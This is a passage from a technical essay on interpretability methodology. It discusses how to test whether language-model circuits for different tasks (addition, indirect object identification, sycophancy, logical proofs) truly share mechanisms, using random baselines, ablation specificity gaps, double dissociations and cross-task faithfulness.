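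Concentration in the same layers could by itself produce an excess of about four. It can't explain the overlap between sycophancy and judging false statements, because that overlap remained significant against random sets matched by layer in all eight models where Pandey ran this test.

Pandey also finds that sycophancy and lying on instruction share 6 of their top 15 heads in Gemma-2-2B, 5.5 times the number expected by chance. But a factual task that requires no judgement of correctness shares 5 of 15 with sycophancy, so the head count alone adds little to the case for a shared circuit in this model. Pandey has further evidence for a shared circuit, including very similar effects of individual connections.

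The baseline also depends on circuit size, because smaller circuits overlap less by chance. Li and Subramani followed OLMo-2-1B through its pretraining and kept only components that appeared in the circuits of at least 95% of a task's examples. These shared components covered 44 to 67% of each example's circuit early in training but far less later, and the Boolean logic circuit eventually became empty. The overlap between any two tasks could therefore fall during training just because their circuits shrank. Researchers who track overlap during training should recalculate the baseline at every checkpoint.

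### An overlap of 13 to 18% in GPT-2

In *Understanding Language Model Circuits through Knowledge Editing*, Ge, Rudzicz and Zhu (2024) used a uniform baseline for circuits made of individual parameters rather than whole components. For each task, they trained a mask that kept 5% of the parameters of GPT-2, an older language model, while preserving its answers. The tasks included classifying facts such as "a cat is a kind of animal", several types of grammatical agreement, and statements that express traits such as risk aversion or extraversion.

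Any two of these circuits had 13 to 18% of their parameters in common, compared with 5% for a random circuit. Ge and colleagues called this a non-negligible similarity and related it to earlier findings that different tasks have overlapping circuits. (Their percentages are shares of one circuit. As Jaccard indices, 13 to 18% would be about 0.07 to 0.10, and the baseline would be 0.026.)

Matching by type would hardly change this baseline, unlike in Gemma. The circuits include about 4% of the attention parameters, 5% of the MLP parameters and 37% of those in LayerNorm, the rescaling steps between components. These figures are probably the share of each type that the circuit includes. Ge and colleagues read them as shares of the circuit, but they don't add up to 100%. LayerNorm's figure is much higher than the others, but it has fewer than 40,000 of GPT-2's roughly 124 million parameters, so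 it can't account for much overlap.

Some other preference for certain parameters could explain the overlap. If training the masks tends to keep parameters from the same third of the model whatever the task, for instance those with the largest weights, the expected overlap is 15%. There is reason to suspect something like this, because the study's range of 13 to 18% covers both closely related and unrelated tasks. Ge and colleagues noticed that even two data sets on the same type of grammatical agreement could have rather different circuits. If relatedness makes so little difference, we can infer little about what two tasks share from an overlap of 15%, even though it is well above 5%.

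### Testing whether a circuit is specific to its task

Overlap measures how many components circuits share but not how much those components matter, so Li and Subramani combined it with ablations. They used the six tasks in the Gemma table above. The models answer the colour and science questions with a letter and the others with a number, a truth value or a name. For every task and model, they extracted circuits from 1,000 examples and measured accuracy on 200 others.

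Both of their attribution methods are variants of attribution patching. EAP-IG averages the gradient over several points between the two inputs. RelP (relevance patching) replaces the gradient with a signal that distributes the model's output backwards through the layers, using fixed rules that preserve the total attribution from one layer to the next. With each method, they built circuits from whole components and from individual neurons, in both cases keeping those in the top 10% in at least half of the examples.

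They first checked whether the same units recur across a task's examples. In the median case, the task's circuit covers 88.6% of an individual example's circuit with EAP-IG and 78.4% with RelP. For neurons, these figures are only 3.9% and 4.5%.

High coverage also has to be compared with a baseline. Li and Subramani report coverage of 91 to 100% for all six tasks in Gemma 2 2B. In this model, the EAP-IG circuit for a single addition problem contains 23.7 of the 26 MLP blocks on average, so any 24 blocks would cover about 91% of it. On the challenging science questions, a random set with the same numbers of heads and blocks as the task's circuit would cover only about 61%. The consistency on the science questions therefore exceeds chance, but most of the consistency on addition follows from the size of the circuits.

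To test whether a circuit matters, they set its components to zero and compared the loss of accuracy with the loss from zeroing a random set of components outside the circuit. The random set is meant to match the circuit's numbers of attention heads and MLP blocks, which is a stricter standard than uniform sampling. A full match isn't possible in Gemma 2 2B, because the addition circuit uses 24 of the 26 MLP blocks and leaves only two for the random set. That set must either be much smaller than the circuit or consist mostly of attention heads, so the comparison partly measures the effect of removing nearly all of the model's MLP blocks.

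To measure how specific a circuit is, Li and Subramani calculated the specificity gap. Let $\Delta_A^B$ be the accuracy that task $A$ loses when the researcher ablates the circuit for task $B$. With six tasks, the gap for $A$ is

$$\Delta_A^A-\frac{1}{5}\sum_{B\neq A}\Delta_A^B$$

Suppose removing the addition circuit lowers performance on addition by 60 percentage points, and removing the circuits of five other tasks, one at a time, lowers it by 50, 55, 55, 60 and 65 points. Those five drops average 57 points, so the gap is only 3 points, even though the addition circuit is clearly important for addition. The real gaps, averaged over tasks, are as follows.

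| Model | Components, EAP-IG | Components, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.4 | 13.1 | 26.0 | 17.9 |
| Gemma 2 2B Instruct | 1.1 | 13.7 | 31.4 | 34.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.6 | 0.1 | 19.9 | 17.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B Instruct | 0.2 | 1.1 | 26.4 | 27.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2.7 | −1.0 | 43.5 | 36.7 |
| Average | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |

For components, removing another task's circuit lowers performance on a task about as much as removing the task's own circuit. The average gap of 5.4 points for RelP comes almost entirely from the two Gemma models. Replacing activations with their averages instead of zeros gave the same pattern, with gaps of 1.6 and 6.9 points for components and 36.1 and 30.7 points for neurons.

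The near-zero gaps for EAP-IG are less conclusive because its circuits include most of the MLP blocks, averaging 20 of 28 in Llama-3.2-3B and more than 32 of 36 in Qwen3-4B. If removing that many blocks ruins a model's performance on everything, the gap will be zero even if each task also relies on a few components of its own. Most component circuits also showed little or no specificity with the top 5% of components, but in Gemma 2 2B that still means removing 10 to 12 MLP blocks. With the top 1%, the addition circuit became specific in most models.

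Neuron circuits raise a different concern because their sizes vary widely. In Gemma 2 2B, the EAP-IG circuit has about 6,900 neurons for the colour questions and about 170 for the challenging science questions. Removing more neurons usually does more damage, so removing the colour circuit could hurt accuracy on the colour questions much more than removing another task's circuit, simply because it is larger. But removing the science circuit's 170 neurons lowers accuracy on the science questions by more than half, while removing another task's circuit, which has about 2,600 neurons on average, lowers it by less than a third. This is strong evidence that the science circuit is specific to its task, because removing it does more damage even though it is much smaller.

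Li and Subramani also tried sparse autoencoders on Gemma 2 2B. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers often hope that these features correspond to meaningful concepts, so circuits built from them might be both consistent and specific. The feature circuits were about as specific as the neuron circuits, with an average gap of 28.3% of the model's original accuracy, compared with 29.7% for the neuron circuits. They were only slightly more consistent, covering 17.3% of each example's circuit instead of 9.4%, and addition accounted for most of that difference. Their main advantage was that they needed only about a tenth as many units.

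Removing all 256 features in the circuit for indirect object identification left accuracy at 100%, but removing the top features of each individual example made the correct name far less probable. Li and Subramani concluded that the features common to most examples encode the sentence template, while those that select the name change from example to example. A circuit of recurring units may therefore reflect the wording of the prompts more than the task's computation. Two such circuits may overlap only because their tasks have similar prompts.

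### Which components unrelated tasks share

To find out where the damage comes from, Li and Subramani split each pair of component circuits into a shared part and one part unique to each task, then ablated each part separately. For this experiment, they kept only components that appeared in every example.

Removing the shared part did the most damage on every task except addition. Removing the components found in only one task's circuit mostly harmed the other tasks at least as much as that task. For Boolean logic, indirect object identification and the colour questions, it did hardly more damage than removing random components. But removing the components found only in the addition circuit destroyed 95% of the accuracy on addition and only 25% on the other tasks. So component circuits can isolate something specific, at least for arithmetic. Addition is also useful in a control pair because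 researchers can distinguish part of its circuit from general-purpose components.

In Llama-3.2-3B, all six EAP-IG circuits share 17 components (14 MLP blocks and three attention heads). Six random circuits with the same numbers of heads and MLP blocks would share only about three MLP blocks and almost certainly no heads.

Li and Subramani examined where the three heads direct their attention. The head in layer 4, mentioned earlier, gives 76% of its attention to the opening marker, a pattern known as an attention sink, and about 10% to the body of the prompt. The head in layer 15 gives 74% to the body of the prompt. It gives 34% of its attention to the digits in addition problems and 47% to the names in indirect object identification. The head in layer 9 divides its attention between the opening marker and the prompt, and attends strongly to the answer labels in multiple-choice questions.

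These attention patterns suggest what the heads do, but not how they contribute to the answer. The 14 MLP blocks, which make up most of the shared set, remain unexplained. Other models have a similar shared set. Hanna and colleagues found every MLP block in every circuit they examined. However, removing the connections common to all their tasks lowered the median overlap only from 0.11 to 0.10.

Attention heads seem to differ more between tasks than MLP blocks do. *K-MSHC* (2025) looked only at attention heads in Gemma-9B. With a loose cut-off, it found about 20% overlap between grammar and arithmetic, but very little among the strongest heads. Researchers may therefore get a clearer result from a control pair if they report heads and MLP blocks separately.

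The shared components also depend on the attribution method. EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task overlap by only 0.23, compared with 0.56 for EAP-IG circuits for different tasks. Much of the disagreement comes from the types of component that each method selects. For indirect object identification in Gemma 2 2B, the EAP-IG circuit has 21 MLP blocks and one head, while the RelP circuit has about four blocks and 17 heads. The two therefore can't overlap by more than about 0.13, even if the methods agree about which blocks and which heads are most important. These differences don't show which method is right. Most of the overlap between unrelated tasks in Gemma may come from EAP-IG overstating the importance of MLP blocks, or the tasks may really depend on the same blocks and RelP understates their importance.

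Even with RelP, some of the highest overlaps are between tasks that share a format. The colour questions overlap with the two sets of science questions by 0.46 to 0.86, and all of them require a letter as the answer. Li and colleagues acknowledge the same problem when they compare artificial prompts with ordinary language. The model answers both with yes or no, so the comparison can't distinguish a shared way of weighing evidence from a shared way of producing the answer.

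### Coarse measurement or real reuse

These results may mean that components are too large a unit. An MLP block in Gemma 2 2B has 9,216 neurons, so two tasks can rely on the same block without using the same neurons. The neuron circuits support this reading, since no pair of tasks overlaps by more than 0.19 except the two sets of science questions.

Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, found a similar difference when comparing versions of a model that had learned to take steps in short proofs. The versions' circuits shared many attention heads, though much of that overlap depended on how the method handled tied scores. Their groups of connections overlapped little, sometimes hardly more than a random baseline.

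On the other reading, models do reuse parts. Li and Subramani suggest that training may produce general operations, such as retrieving an item from the prompt, that support many tasks. The head in layer 15 of Llama-3.2-3B would fit this, since it attends to digits in one task and names in another. Low overlap between neuron circuits doesn't rule this out, because these circuits leave out about 96% of the neurons that matter in a typical example. An operation that uses slightly different neurons each time would be missing from both tasks' circuits.

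Both readings can be true of different components, and several experiments could help to tell them apart.

The simplest test would compare neurons between individual examples instead of whole tasks. If two addition problems share many more neurons than an addition problem and a science question do, the neuron measure can detect shared processing, and low overlap between tasks is informative. If they share hardly any more, the measure is too fine to show reuse even within a task. The random baseline should draw neurons from the same MLP blocks as the real circuits, because otherwise circuits concentrated in the same layers would overlap more than the baseline for that reason alone.

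Another approach is to compare what a shared component writes to the residual stream in each task, as Pandey did for attention heads. Agreeing with a user's opinion, where there is no fact to get wrong, involves many of the same heads as judging a statement to be false. But the heads write in nearly perpendicular directions in the two tasks, with a cosine below 0.14 in absolute value, where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means identical. For sycophancy about facts and judging a statement to be false, the cosines for individual heads were between 0.43 and 0.81. The overlap in heads alone would have suggested a shared mechanism in both cases. Similar directions are better evidence, but they also need an unrelated pair for comparison, since any two tasks that end in "yes" may push the model in the same direction.

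An even more convincing test would be to remove only the direction that a shared component uses for addition, leaving the rest of its output intact. Performance should drop on both addition and the science questions if the component performs the same operation for both, but only on addition if it carries out a separate process for each.

A shared operation doesn't support a claim about one particular pair if every task uses it, so the researcher should also check that removing the direction lowers performance much less on other tasks, such as indirect object identification and Boolean logic.

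## Running one task's circuit on another task

Two circuits can share most of their components and still differ in the few that determine the answer. Interventions can reveal this difference because they measure what a circuit does. A researcher can leave only the addition circuit working and test whether the model can still subtract, or remove the addition circuit and test which other tasks the model can no longer do.

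### Keeping a circuit and removing it

Leaving one task's circuit working on a different task gives its cross-task faithfulness, which Kisako and colleagues measured in their 2026 study of arithmetic and language circuits. When the circuit $C_A$ for task $A$ runs on task $B$, the formula for faithfulness becomes

$$F_{A\to B}=\frac{m_B(C_A)-m_B(\varnothing)}{m_B(N)-m_B(\varnothing)}$$

where $m_B$ is performance on task $B$ and the other symbols are as before. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, proposed this comparison. They assumed that if a model solves two tasks in the same way, each task's circuit should work on the other task.

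Suppose the addition circuit scores 0.75 on subtraction, the copying circuit scores 0.1, and subtraction's own circuit scores only 0.85. The researcher can divide the first two scores by 0.85, which gives 0.88 for addition and 0.12 for copying.

Cross-task faithfulness, unlike overlap, can depend on which task's circuit is run on the other task. For example, if addition includes copying as one of its steps, the addition circuit may be able to copy even though the copying circuit can't add.

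Keeping only the circuit shows whether it is sufficient for a task, while removing it shows whether the task needs it. A circuit can be sufficient without being necessary. For example, if two heads can each fetch the digits of a number and the circuit contains only one of them, the circuit may work well alone, but removing it will do little harm because the other head remains.

### Single and double dissociations

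The effect of removing a circuit is hard to interpret without a second task and a second circuit. The table gives invented accuracy losses, in percentage points, for three possible results.

| Result | Remove A's circuit: loss on A | Remove A's circuit: loss on B | Remove B's circuit: loss on A | Remove B's circuit: loss on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General damage | 60 | 58 | 57 | 61 |
| Single dissociation | 60 | 5 | 55 | 60 |
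| Double dissociation | 60 | 5 | 4 | 60 |

General damage may mean that the tasks share a mechanism, or that each removal broke something every task needs. Removing most of Li and Subramani's component circuits caused general damage, so the circuits' specificity gaps were close to zero. Testing a third task can separate the two explanations. If removing the addition circuit lowers the score by 60 points on addition and 55 on subtraction but only 5 on copying, the removal didn't break something that every task needs.

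Hanna and colleagues, in their work on formal and functional language tasks, describe how AlKhamissi and colleagues selected "language neurons", those whose activations differed most between sentences and lists of non-words. Setting these neurons to zero harmed the model's performance. Hanna's team objects that a few neurons in language models have activations up to 20 times as large as others in the same layer. A method based on differences in activation is likely to select these neurons, and zeroing them would harm almost any ability. Testing the damaged model on sums written in digits would help to show whether the harm was specific to language.

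In the single dissociation, removing either circuit hurts performance on task A, but only removing task B's own circuit hurts performance on B. Perhaps A requires everything that B requires and more. Or A may just be more fragile. Random damage would probably hurt the addition of long numbers more than the addition of short ones, even if the model used the same components for both.

Fragility alone can't explain a double dissociation, in which each task is affected more than the other when its own circuit is missing. Hans-Lukas Teuber introduced the term in neuropsychology in 1955. In a well-known example, the patient H.M. could repeat a short list of digits normally but could hardly form lasting memories. Another patient, K.F., could repeat only one or two digits but had normal long-term learning. If the only difference were that one test was harder, both patients should have done worse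 on that test.

John Dunn and Kim Kirsner made the main objection to this reasoning in papers from 1988 and 2003. They argued that a double dissociation implies separate processes only if one already assumes that each task depends mainly on one process and that an injury can affect one process alone. Two tasks can share most of their steps and still dissociate because of the steps they don't share. For example, David Plaut reported in 1995 that damaging an artificial network trained to read words could produce a double dissociation between concrete and abstract words, although the network had no separate module for either.

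If two tasks share a step and both circuits are complete, the step should appear in both, so removing either circuit should harm both tasks. But patching can miss a shared step, because it only finds components whose activations differ between the original and the corrupted prompt. If both prompts are additions, a head that detects the plus sign behaves the same way in each, and the circuit will leave it out. Addition and copying could therefore show a double dissociation even if both depend on the same head for reading the instruction.

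The best evidence for a shared mechanism is that removing either circuit of the related pair harms both of its tasks, while the control pair shows a double dissociation, where removing each circuit harms its own task but not the other. The control result doesn't prove that the control tasks have nothing in common, but it shows that removing a circuit can have a selective effect in this model.

### Repairing one task with heads from another

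Merullo and colleagues went beyond removing components and used one task's circuit to predict how to improve GPT-2 Medium's performance on another. In the Colored Objects task, the model sees one worked example, then reads about three objects of different colours and has to name the colour of one.

The model solves Colored Objects much as it solves indirect object identification, where some heads detect that a name occurs twice. Inhibition heads then steer the mover heads away from the repeated name, and the mover heads copy the other one. In Colored Objects, largely the same heads detect that the question repeats the name of an object, and largely the same mover heads copy the answer. The middle step differs in that "content gatherer" heads pass the mover heads information on which object the question concerns.

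The circuits share 25 of 32 heads, which gives the 78% overlap. The other seven are the three content gatherer heads, the three inhibition heads and a negative mover head, which lowers the score of whatever it attends to.

GPT-2 Medium always chose one of the three colours in the question, but it was right only 49.6% of the time. Merullo and colleagues guessed that it would do better if the four heads missing from this circuit did what they do in indirect object identification. They forced these heads to divide their attention between the two wrong colours.

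| Heads directed at the wrong colours | Accuracy on Colored Objects |
|---|---|
| None | 49.6% |
| Negative mover head | 78.1% |
| Three inhibition heads | 81.5% |
| All four | 93.7% |

The intervention with all four heads introduced no new mistakes. But the result for the negative mover head is weak evidence of a shared circuit, because this head lowers the score of any word it attends to. Making it attend to the wrong colours therefore makes the right one more likely, however the rest of the model works.

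The inhibition heads are more informative because they act mainly through the mover heads. After the intervention, the mover heads attended less to the wrong colours and at least as much as before to the right one, and their contribution to the correct answer roughly tripled. These changes are what we would expect from the circuit for indirect object identification.

Even so, the researchers had to know which colours were wrong to direct the heads at them, so they gave the model information it had failed to work out. A useful control would direct other heads from the same layers at the wrong colours. Merullo and colleagues used random heads as a control in a different experiment. When they stopped the content gatherer heads from attending to the question, accuracy fell to 35%, close to guessing among three colours. Doing the same to three random heads from the same layers left accuracy at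 49.9%.

Their appendix also compares the pair with two less similar tasks. One asks for a plausible end year ("The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17") and the other asks for the capital of a country. The reported overlaps are low. For the year task, 17% of the components are also in the circuit for indirect object identification, and 22% are in the one for Colored Objects. For the capitals task, 25% of the components appear in both.

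These figures make the contrast look larger than it is, because the circuits for the original pair contain only attention heads. Nine of the 18 components for the year task and nine of the 16 for capitals are MLP blocks, which could not have matched anything in those circuits. Comparing only the heads is fairer.

| Task | Heads in its circuit | Heads shared with the original pair |
|---|---|---|
| End year | 9 | 3 with indirect object identification (33%), 4 with Colored Objects (44%) |
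| Capital | 7 | 4 with both (57%) |
| Indirect object identification | 29 | 25 with Colored Objects (86%) |
| Colored Objects | 28 | 25 with indirect object identification (89%) |

The original pair still stands out, but the four heads it shares with the capitals task are all mover heads, so part of the pair's overlap reflects a general way of copying information into the answer. The repair is better evidence that the two original tasks share more than this, because it depends on the inhibition heads influencing the mover heads in a particular way.

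### Overlap without transfer

Hanna and colleagues compared overlap with cross-task faithfulness for nine tasks in GPT-2 small. For each task, they used the smallest circuit they had found that kept at least 85% of the model's performance. Every pair of circuits had a component overlap of at least about 0.25, but most circuits had a cross-task faithfulness close to zero. In this comparison, an overlap of 0.25 is almost no help in predicting whether one circuit can do the other's task.

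Overlap and transfer correlated strongly, at 0.86. However, Hanna's team warns against using one to predict the other, since circuits with almost no overlap unsurprisingly don't transfer and nearly identical ones do. Transfer is less certain when overlap is intermediate. Two versions of the year task, one with prices and one with a sequence of numbers, had an overlap of 0.64, and each version's circuit worked well on the other. Naming the country of a capital and naming the category of a thing ("diamonds, and other" should lead to "gems") had a similar overlap of 0.58. The category circuit scored 0.61 on the capitals task, but the capitals circuit scored only 0.2 on the category task.

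The capital and category tasks both require the model to retrieve a property of a word, so they aren't a control pair. Hanna and colleagues give this shared requirement as the likely reason for the high overlap. They attribute the one-sided transfer to the size of the category circuit, which is much larger than the others and also has moderate scores on subject–verb agreement and gender stereotypes.

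The researchers also tried the share of one circuit that another contains as a predictor. Unlike the Jaccard index, this share can change when the two circuits are swapped, as can the result of running one task's circuit on the other task. It reflected the size of the category circuit but overestimated the similarity of other pairs, including the categories and the year task.

Low cross-task faithfulness doesn't prove that two tasks use different mechanisms either. For indirect object identification, a circuit with at least 90% of the components that earlier researchers had found by hand recovered none of the model's performance. For the year task, the equivalent circuit recovered 51%. A single missing connection can have a large effect. One attribution method's circuits for subject–verb agreement left out the connection from the input to the first MLP block, and they failed completely until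 they had 1,000 connections. If task A's circuit lacks one connection that task B requires, it will fail on task B even if the tasks share every other step.

Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024), in *Circuit Compositions*, compared tasks with a known relationship. They trained a small transformer with about 58 million parameters to edit strings, and then found a circuit of neurons for each of ten operations. These are the results of six operations on the string A B C D:

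| Operation | Output |
|---|---|
| copy | A B C D |
| echo | A B C D D |
| repeat | A B C D A B C D |
| reverse | D C B A |
| swap | D B C A |
| shift | B C D A |

The researchers also tested their method on transformers they had built with known circuits for copy, echo, reverse and swap. The method recovered every neuron in these circuits, so a faulty search is a less likely explanation for the results on the trained model.

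Most pairs of circuits in the trained model had an overlap between 0.20 and 0.30. The reverse, swap and shift circuits overlapped more, between 0.36 and 0.42, but transferred to one another less well than some other pairs did. For instance, the swap circuit solved only 27% of the reversal examples, while the repeat circuit solved 90% of the copying examples.

Differences in circuit size help explain this. The copy circuit is the smallest, and the other circuits contain most of it. If a circuit with 100 neurons lies entirely inside one with 400, their overlap is only 0.25, yet the larger circuit contains everything needed for the smaller one's task. Two circuits of 400 neurons with an overlap of 0.40 share about 229 neurons, but each may still lack something essential to the other's task.

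Mondorf and colleagues also found that a circuit can appear to transfer between tasks because their answers are alike. They measured how closely a circuit's predictions matched those of the full model, on a scale from 0 to 1. The copy circuit scored 0.64 on the swap task. Swap changes only the first and last characters, so a model that copies the string will get all the others right. On the characters that differ, the copy circuit scored 0.01. Control pairs with similar outputs, such as copying and reversing a string, therefore need a score that counts only the positions where the right answers differ.

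### A separation that overlap misses

Some differences between tasks show up only in cross-task faithfulness. Hanna and colleagues studied formal and functional language tasks in five models with about 2 to 8 billion parameters. The formal tasks test whether a model gets the form of language right, for example by choosing between "is" and "are" or making an invented noun plural. The functional tasks use language for something else, such as recalling a capital or working out who received an object.

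| Tasks compared | Median overlap | Median cross-task faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Two formal tasks | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Two functional tasks | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| One formal and one functional task | 0.11 | 0.01 in one direction, 0.05 in the other |

The circuits for formal tasks overlap with each other hardly more than with the circuits for functional tasks. Grouping the tasks by their patterns of overlap mixes the two kinds, but grouping them by which circuits can perform them puts all five formal tasks together. The division is clearer when the circuits are made of whole components or neurons instead of connections.

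A test of whether overlap exceeds chance would not have revealed this. Almost every overlap in the study is significant when compared with circuits drawn uniformly at random, the baseline Hanna's team warns about. Pairs of the same kind and mixed pairs both pass, so the test can't distinguish them.

But the median scores are low even within a group. A typical circuit for one formal task recovers only about a tenth of the performance on another. This suggests that formal tasks share some processing but not a single mechanism.

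Indirect object identification and Colored Objects were among the more similar tasks by overlap here too. These two and a task about which object is in which box had an average overlap of 0.27, but the group stood out much less in cross-task faithfulness. The larger models may reuse some parts across these tasks without one task's circuit being able to replace another's.

The study also contains two tasks that work much like negative controls. All the functional tasks use sentences, so their circuits might overlap with the formal ones only because both process language. To test this, the researchers added simple arithmetic written in symbols and a task called Echo, in which the model repeats the last of four random tokens. These two tasks had an average overlap of 0.09 with the formal tasks, almost as much as the functional tasks did, so processing sentences explains little of the overlap.

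### Adding and removing parts of a known combination

When a task is built from simpler ones, researchers can predict which circuits it should use. Sheng and Fu trained transformers with about 416 million parameters to predict the next step in short logical proofs. Some proofs need only one rule, such as concluding "p and q" from p and q, while others combine rules. To prove "(p and q) or r" without a proof of r, the model has to prove the left side with the "and" rule and then apply a rule for "or".

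Sheng and Fu tested whether the combined proofs rely on the simpler circuits by comparing three sets of components. For each set, they kept only those components working and ran the model on the combined proofs.

- The matched set contains the circuits for the single rules that the proof needs.
- The mismatched set contains circuits for other single rules from the same model.
- The random set has the same size as the circuit it is compared with, and the same distribution over layers and types of component.

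The mismatched set makes this comparison close to a control pair. A random set would probably fail even if any circuit for logical proofs could do the task, because it is unlikely to contain a working path from input to output. The mismatched circuits can process a proof and produce an answer in the right format. If the matched set does much better than the mismatched one, the rules themselves probably matter. If both do equally well, the combined proofs may need only components that handle the format. Sheng and Fu note that cues from the shared format can still matter in their tasks.

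One weakness of the mismatched set is that the researchers chose it for its low overlap. A set with few of the relevant components is likely to fail whichever rules it came from. A fairer comparison would use a set chosen only by its rules and equal in size to the matched set.

Sheng and Fu also removed what they call bridge components, which appear in the circuit for a combined proof but in none of the circuits for its single rules. In a model with 75% of its weights set to zero, removing these components lowered accuracy on the five combined tasks from 97.5–100% to 29.5–94%, while accuracy on the single rules stayed at 99.5% or above.

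This is a single dissociation. The single rules were almost certain to survive, because their circuits don't contain the bridge components and can work without the rest of the model. The loss on the combined proofs is more informative, but these proofs are longer and may be more fragile. To check for this, the researchers compared some of the bridge components with other components from the same circuits, matched by type, layer and score. In this comparison, the damage was more selective for some tasks than for others. If the model combines rules, the reverse experiment couldn't produce a double dissociation, because removing a single rule's circuit should also harm the combined proofs.

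The study also relates bridge components to learning. In one set of models, bridge components made up 34% of the circuit, and reinforcement learning improved accuracy on combined proofs by 25 percentage points. In another, they made up 16%, and accuracy improved by 31 points. In all the other sets, bridge components made up at most 5.4% of the circuit, and the models performed worse on the combined proofs. Sheng and Fu treat this as only a broad pattern, which seems right, since of the two sets that improved, the one with the larger improvement had the smaller share of bridge components.

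### Low overlap with similar functions

Two tasks' circuits can also look different even when the model uses them in the same way. Merullo and colleagues repeated part of their analysis in two larger models and compared the ten most important heads for each task. Indirect object identification and Colored Objects shared five of these heads in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL. Judged by overlap alone, the shared mechanism would seem to be absent from GPT-2 XL.

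But the researchers found that five of the ten heads for indirect object identification in GPT-2 XL played the same role in Colored Objects, four as mover heads and one as a negative mover head. These five weren't among the ten most important heads for both tasks. A larger model has more heads that can do the same job, so the most important ones are less likely to be the same across tasks. However, the roles are only rough descriptions, and two unrelated tasks may both have mover heads.

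Sheng and Fu cite 2026 work by Chen and colleagues, who searched for circuits while penalizing overlap and found that different circuits could support the same task. If so, low overlap between two tasks' circuits may only mean that the method happened to produce a different circuit for each. A researcher can test this by extracting several circuits for each task and checking whether circuits for different tasks overlap less than circuits for the same task.

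The extraction method can also make circuits look more alike than they are. Sheng and Fu compared an ordinary model with one that had 75% of its weights set to zero, using the ten heads with the most connections in each circuit. The average overlap was 0.67 for proofs that both models solved. However, many heads had equal scores, and the program broke these ties by numerical order, so it tended to choose the same heads in both models. When Sheng and Fu broke the ties at random, the overlap fell to 0.03.

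Suppose all 1,024 heads in each model have the same score. Choosing the first ten gives an overlap of 1, even though the scores contain no information, while choosing ten at random gives about 0.005. A control pair would reveal the problem because its overlap would be just as high.

Sheng and Fu then used a second method, based on individual weights, which produced no ties among the top ten heads. The overlap was 0.006, almost exactly the value expected by chance. In 16 of 18 cases, removing the most important weights harmed the model more than removing matched random weights did, so the low overlap wasn't simply a failure to find weights that matter. But the low overlap doesn't show whether the two models carry out the proofs differently. For two tasks in the same model, cross-task faithfulness can help show whether the computations differ, as it did for Rai and colleagues' circuits for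 addition in digits and in words.

### When cross-task faithfulness is misleading

A score of 0.6 can look like 60% of an ability, but its meaning depends on the corrupted prompt. If that prompt has a different right answer, a fully corrupted model will prefer the wrong answer to the original question. The score then starts from a strong preference for the wrong answer, and a model that prefers neither can already have a high score. With the logit difference or a similar measure of preference, a model that is indifferent between the right and the wrong answer scores

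$$F_{\text{indifferent}}=\frac{-m(\varnothing)}{m(N)-m(\varnothing)}$$

Hanna and colleagues report both baselines for their tasks in GPT-2 small, so one can calculate this value for each task. The first three tasks use logit differences, and the others use probability differences.

| Task | Full model | Corrupted prompt | Score of an indifferent model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | 3.80 | 0.03 | −0.01 |
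| Country of a capital | 6.12 | −6.72 | 0.52 |
| Gender stereotypes | 0.88 | −3.22 | 0.79 |
| Subject–verb agreement | 0.16 | −0.16 | 0.50 |
| Categories | 0.21 | −0.07 | 0.25 |
| End year | 0.81 | −0.46 | 0.36 |

This changes how to interpret the category circuit's score of 0.61 on capitals. Hanna's team divided each score by the score of the task's own circuit, which was at least 0.85. If the capitals circuit scored at most 1, the category circuit's score before this division was between 0.52 and 0.61. That corresponds to an average logit difference between about −0.1 and 1.1, compared with 6.12 for the full model. So with only the category circuit working, the model has little or no preference for the right country. The circuit does counteract the corrupted prompt, but it can hardly be said to do the task.

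Researchers can avoid this misunderstanding by reporting accuracy or the original logit difference along with the score. They should also compare the related circuit with an unrelated one on the same task, because both scores then have the same starting point.

The values used for ablation also affect the score. Mondorf and colleagues replaced each ablated neuron's activation with its average on the circuit's own task, even when testing the circuit on another task. When the copy circuit runs on swap, the rest of the network therefore holds values typical of copying. These values may make the model more likely to copy, which could partly explain why the circuit scored only 0.01 on the characters that differ. Averages from swap could instead push the model toward swapping. Trying both would show how much of the score comes from the ablated neurons. Mondorf and colleagues also found that circuits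 identified by ablating with zeros contained noticeably different neurons from those identified with averages, even when both were faithful.

In their 2022 study of indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, Wang and colleagues found backup heads that took over some of the work when the usual mover heads were missing. Such heads can hide the effect of removing a circuit, and they can also make two tasks seem to share a mechanism when one task's circuit is run on the other. Suppose the model normally subtracts with one head, but a head in the addition circuit can do the same job when that head is unavailable. The addition circuit will then score well on subtraction, although the model ordinarily uses different heads for the two tasks. Cross-task faithfulness measures what a circuit can do when the rest of the model is disabled. To find out what the model normally does, the researcher should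 also remove the addition circuit from the intact model and measure how much its subtraction performance drops.

A circuit from another task may even score highly because it lacks components that work against the right answer. Hanna and colleagues point out that cross-task faithfulness increases with components that help with a task but doesn't show whether the circuit includes every component that affects the task.

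Finally, a large enough circuit can perform almost any task. In Mondorf and colleagues' experiments, the circuit for putting the second string before the first kept 39% of the neurons, more than any other, and did well on all four two-string operations. Combining circuits can have a similar effect. Neither the repeat circuit nor the reverse circuit can perform echo, but together they solve 78% of the examples. The researchers suggest that the model may build echo from parts of both, but the combination also has more neurons than either circuit. Comparing it with other combinations of the same size would help separate these explanations.

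In the study of formal and functional tasks, the circuit for tracking objects in boxes was among the largest but performed poorly on other tasks. Still, size affects scores enough that researchers should test circuits of several sizes. If the addition circuit scores 0.95 on subtraction and the copying circuit scores 0.90, both may simply be too large. If they instead score 0.60 and 0.10 when each contains only 2% of the connections, size can't explain the difference, and the case that addition and subtraction share a mechanism is much stronger.

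## Controls that randomize the network, the labels or the circuit

A control pair changes the tasks but keeps the trained network and the method, so it can't show whether the method would find a circuit where there is none. Many methods always return a circuit. A researcher who keeps the top 5% of edges, for example, gets a circuit from any network, even one with random weights. If the circuits for her control pair hardly overlap, she knows they differ, but both could still be artefacts.

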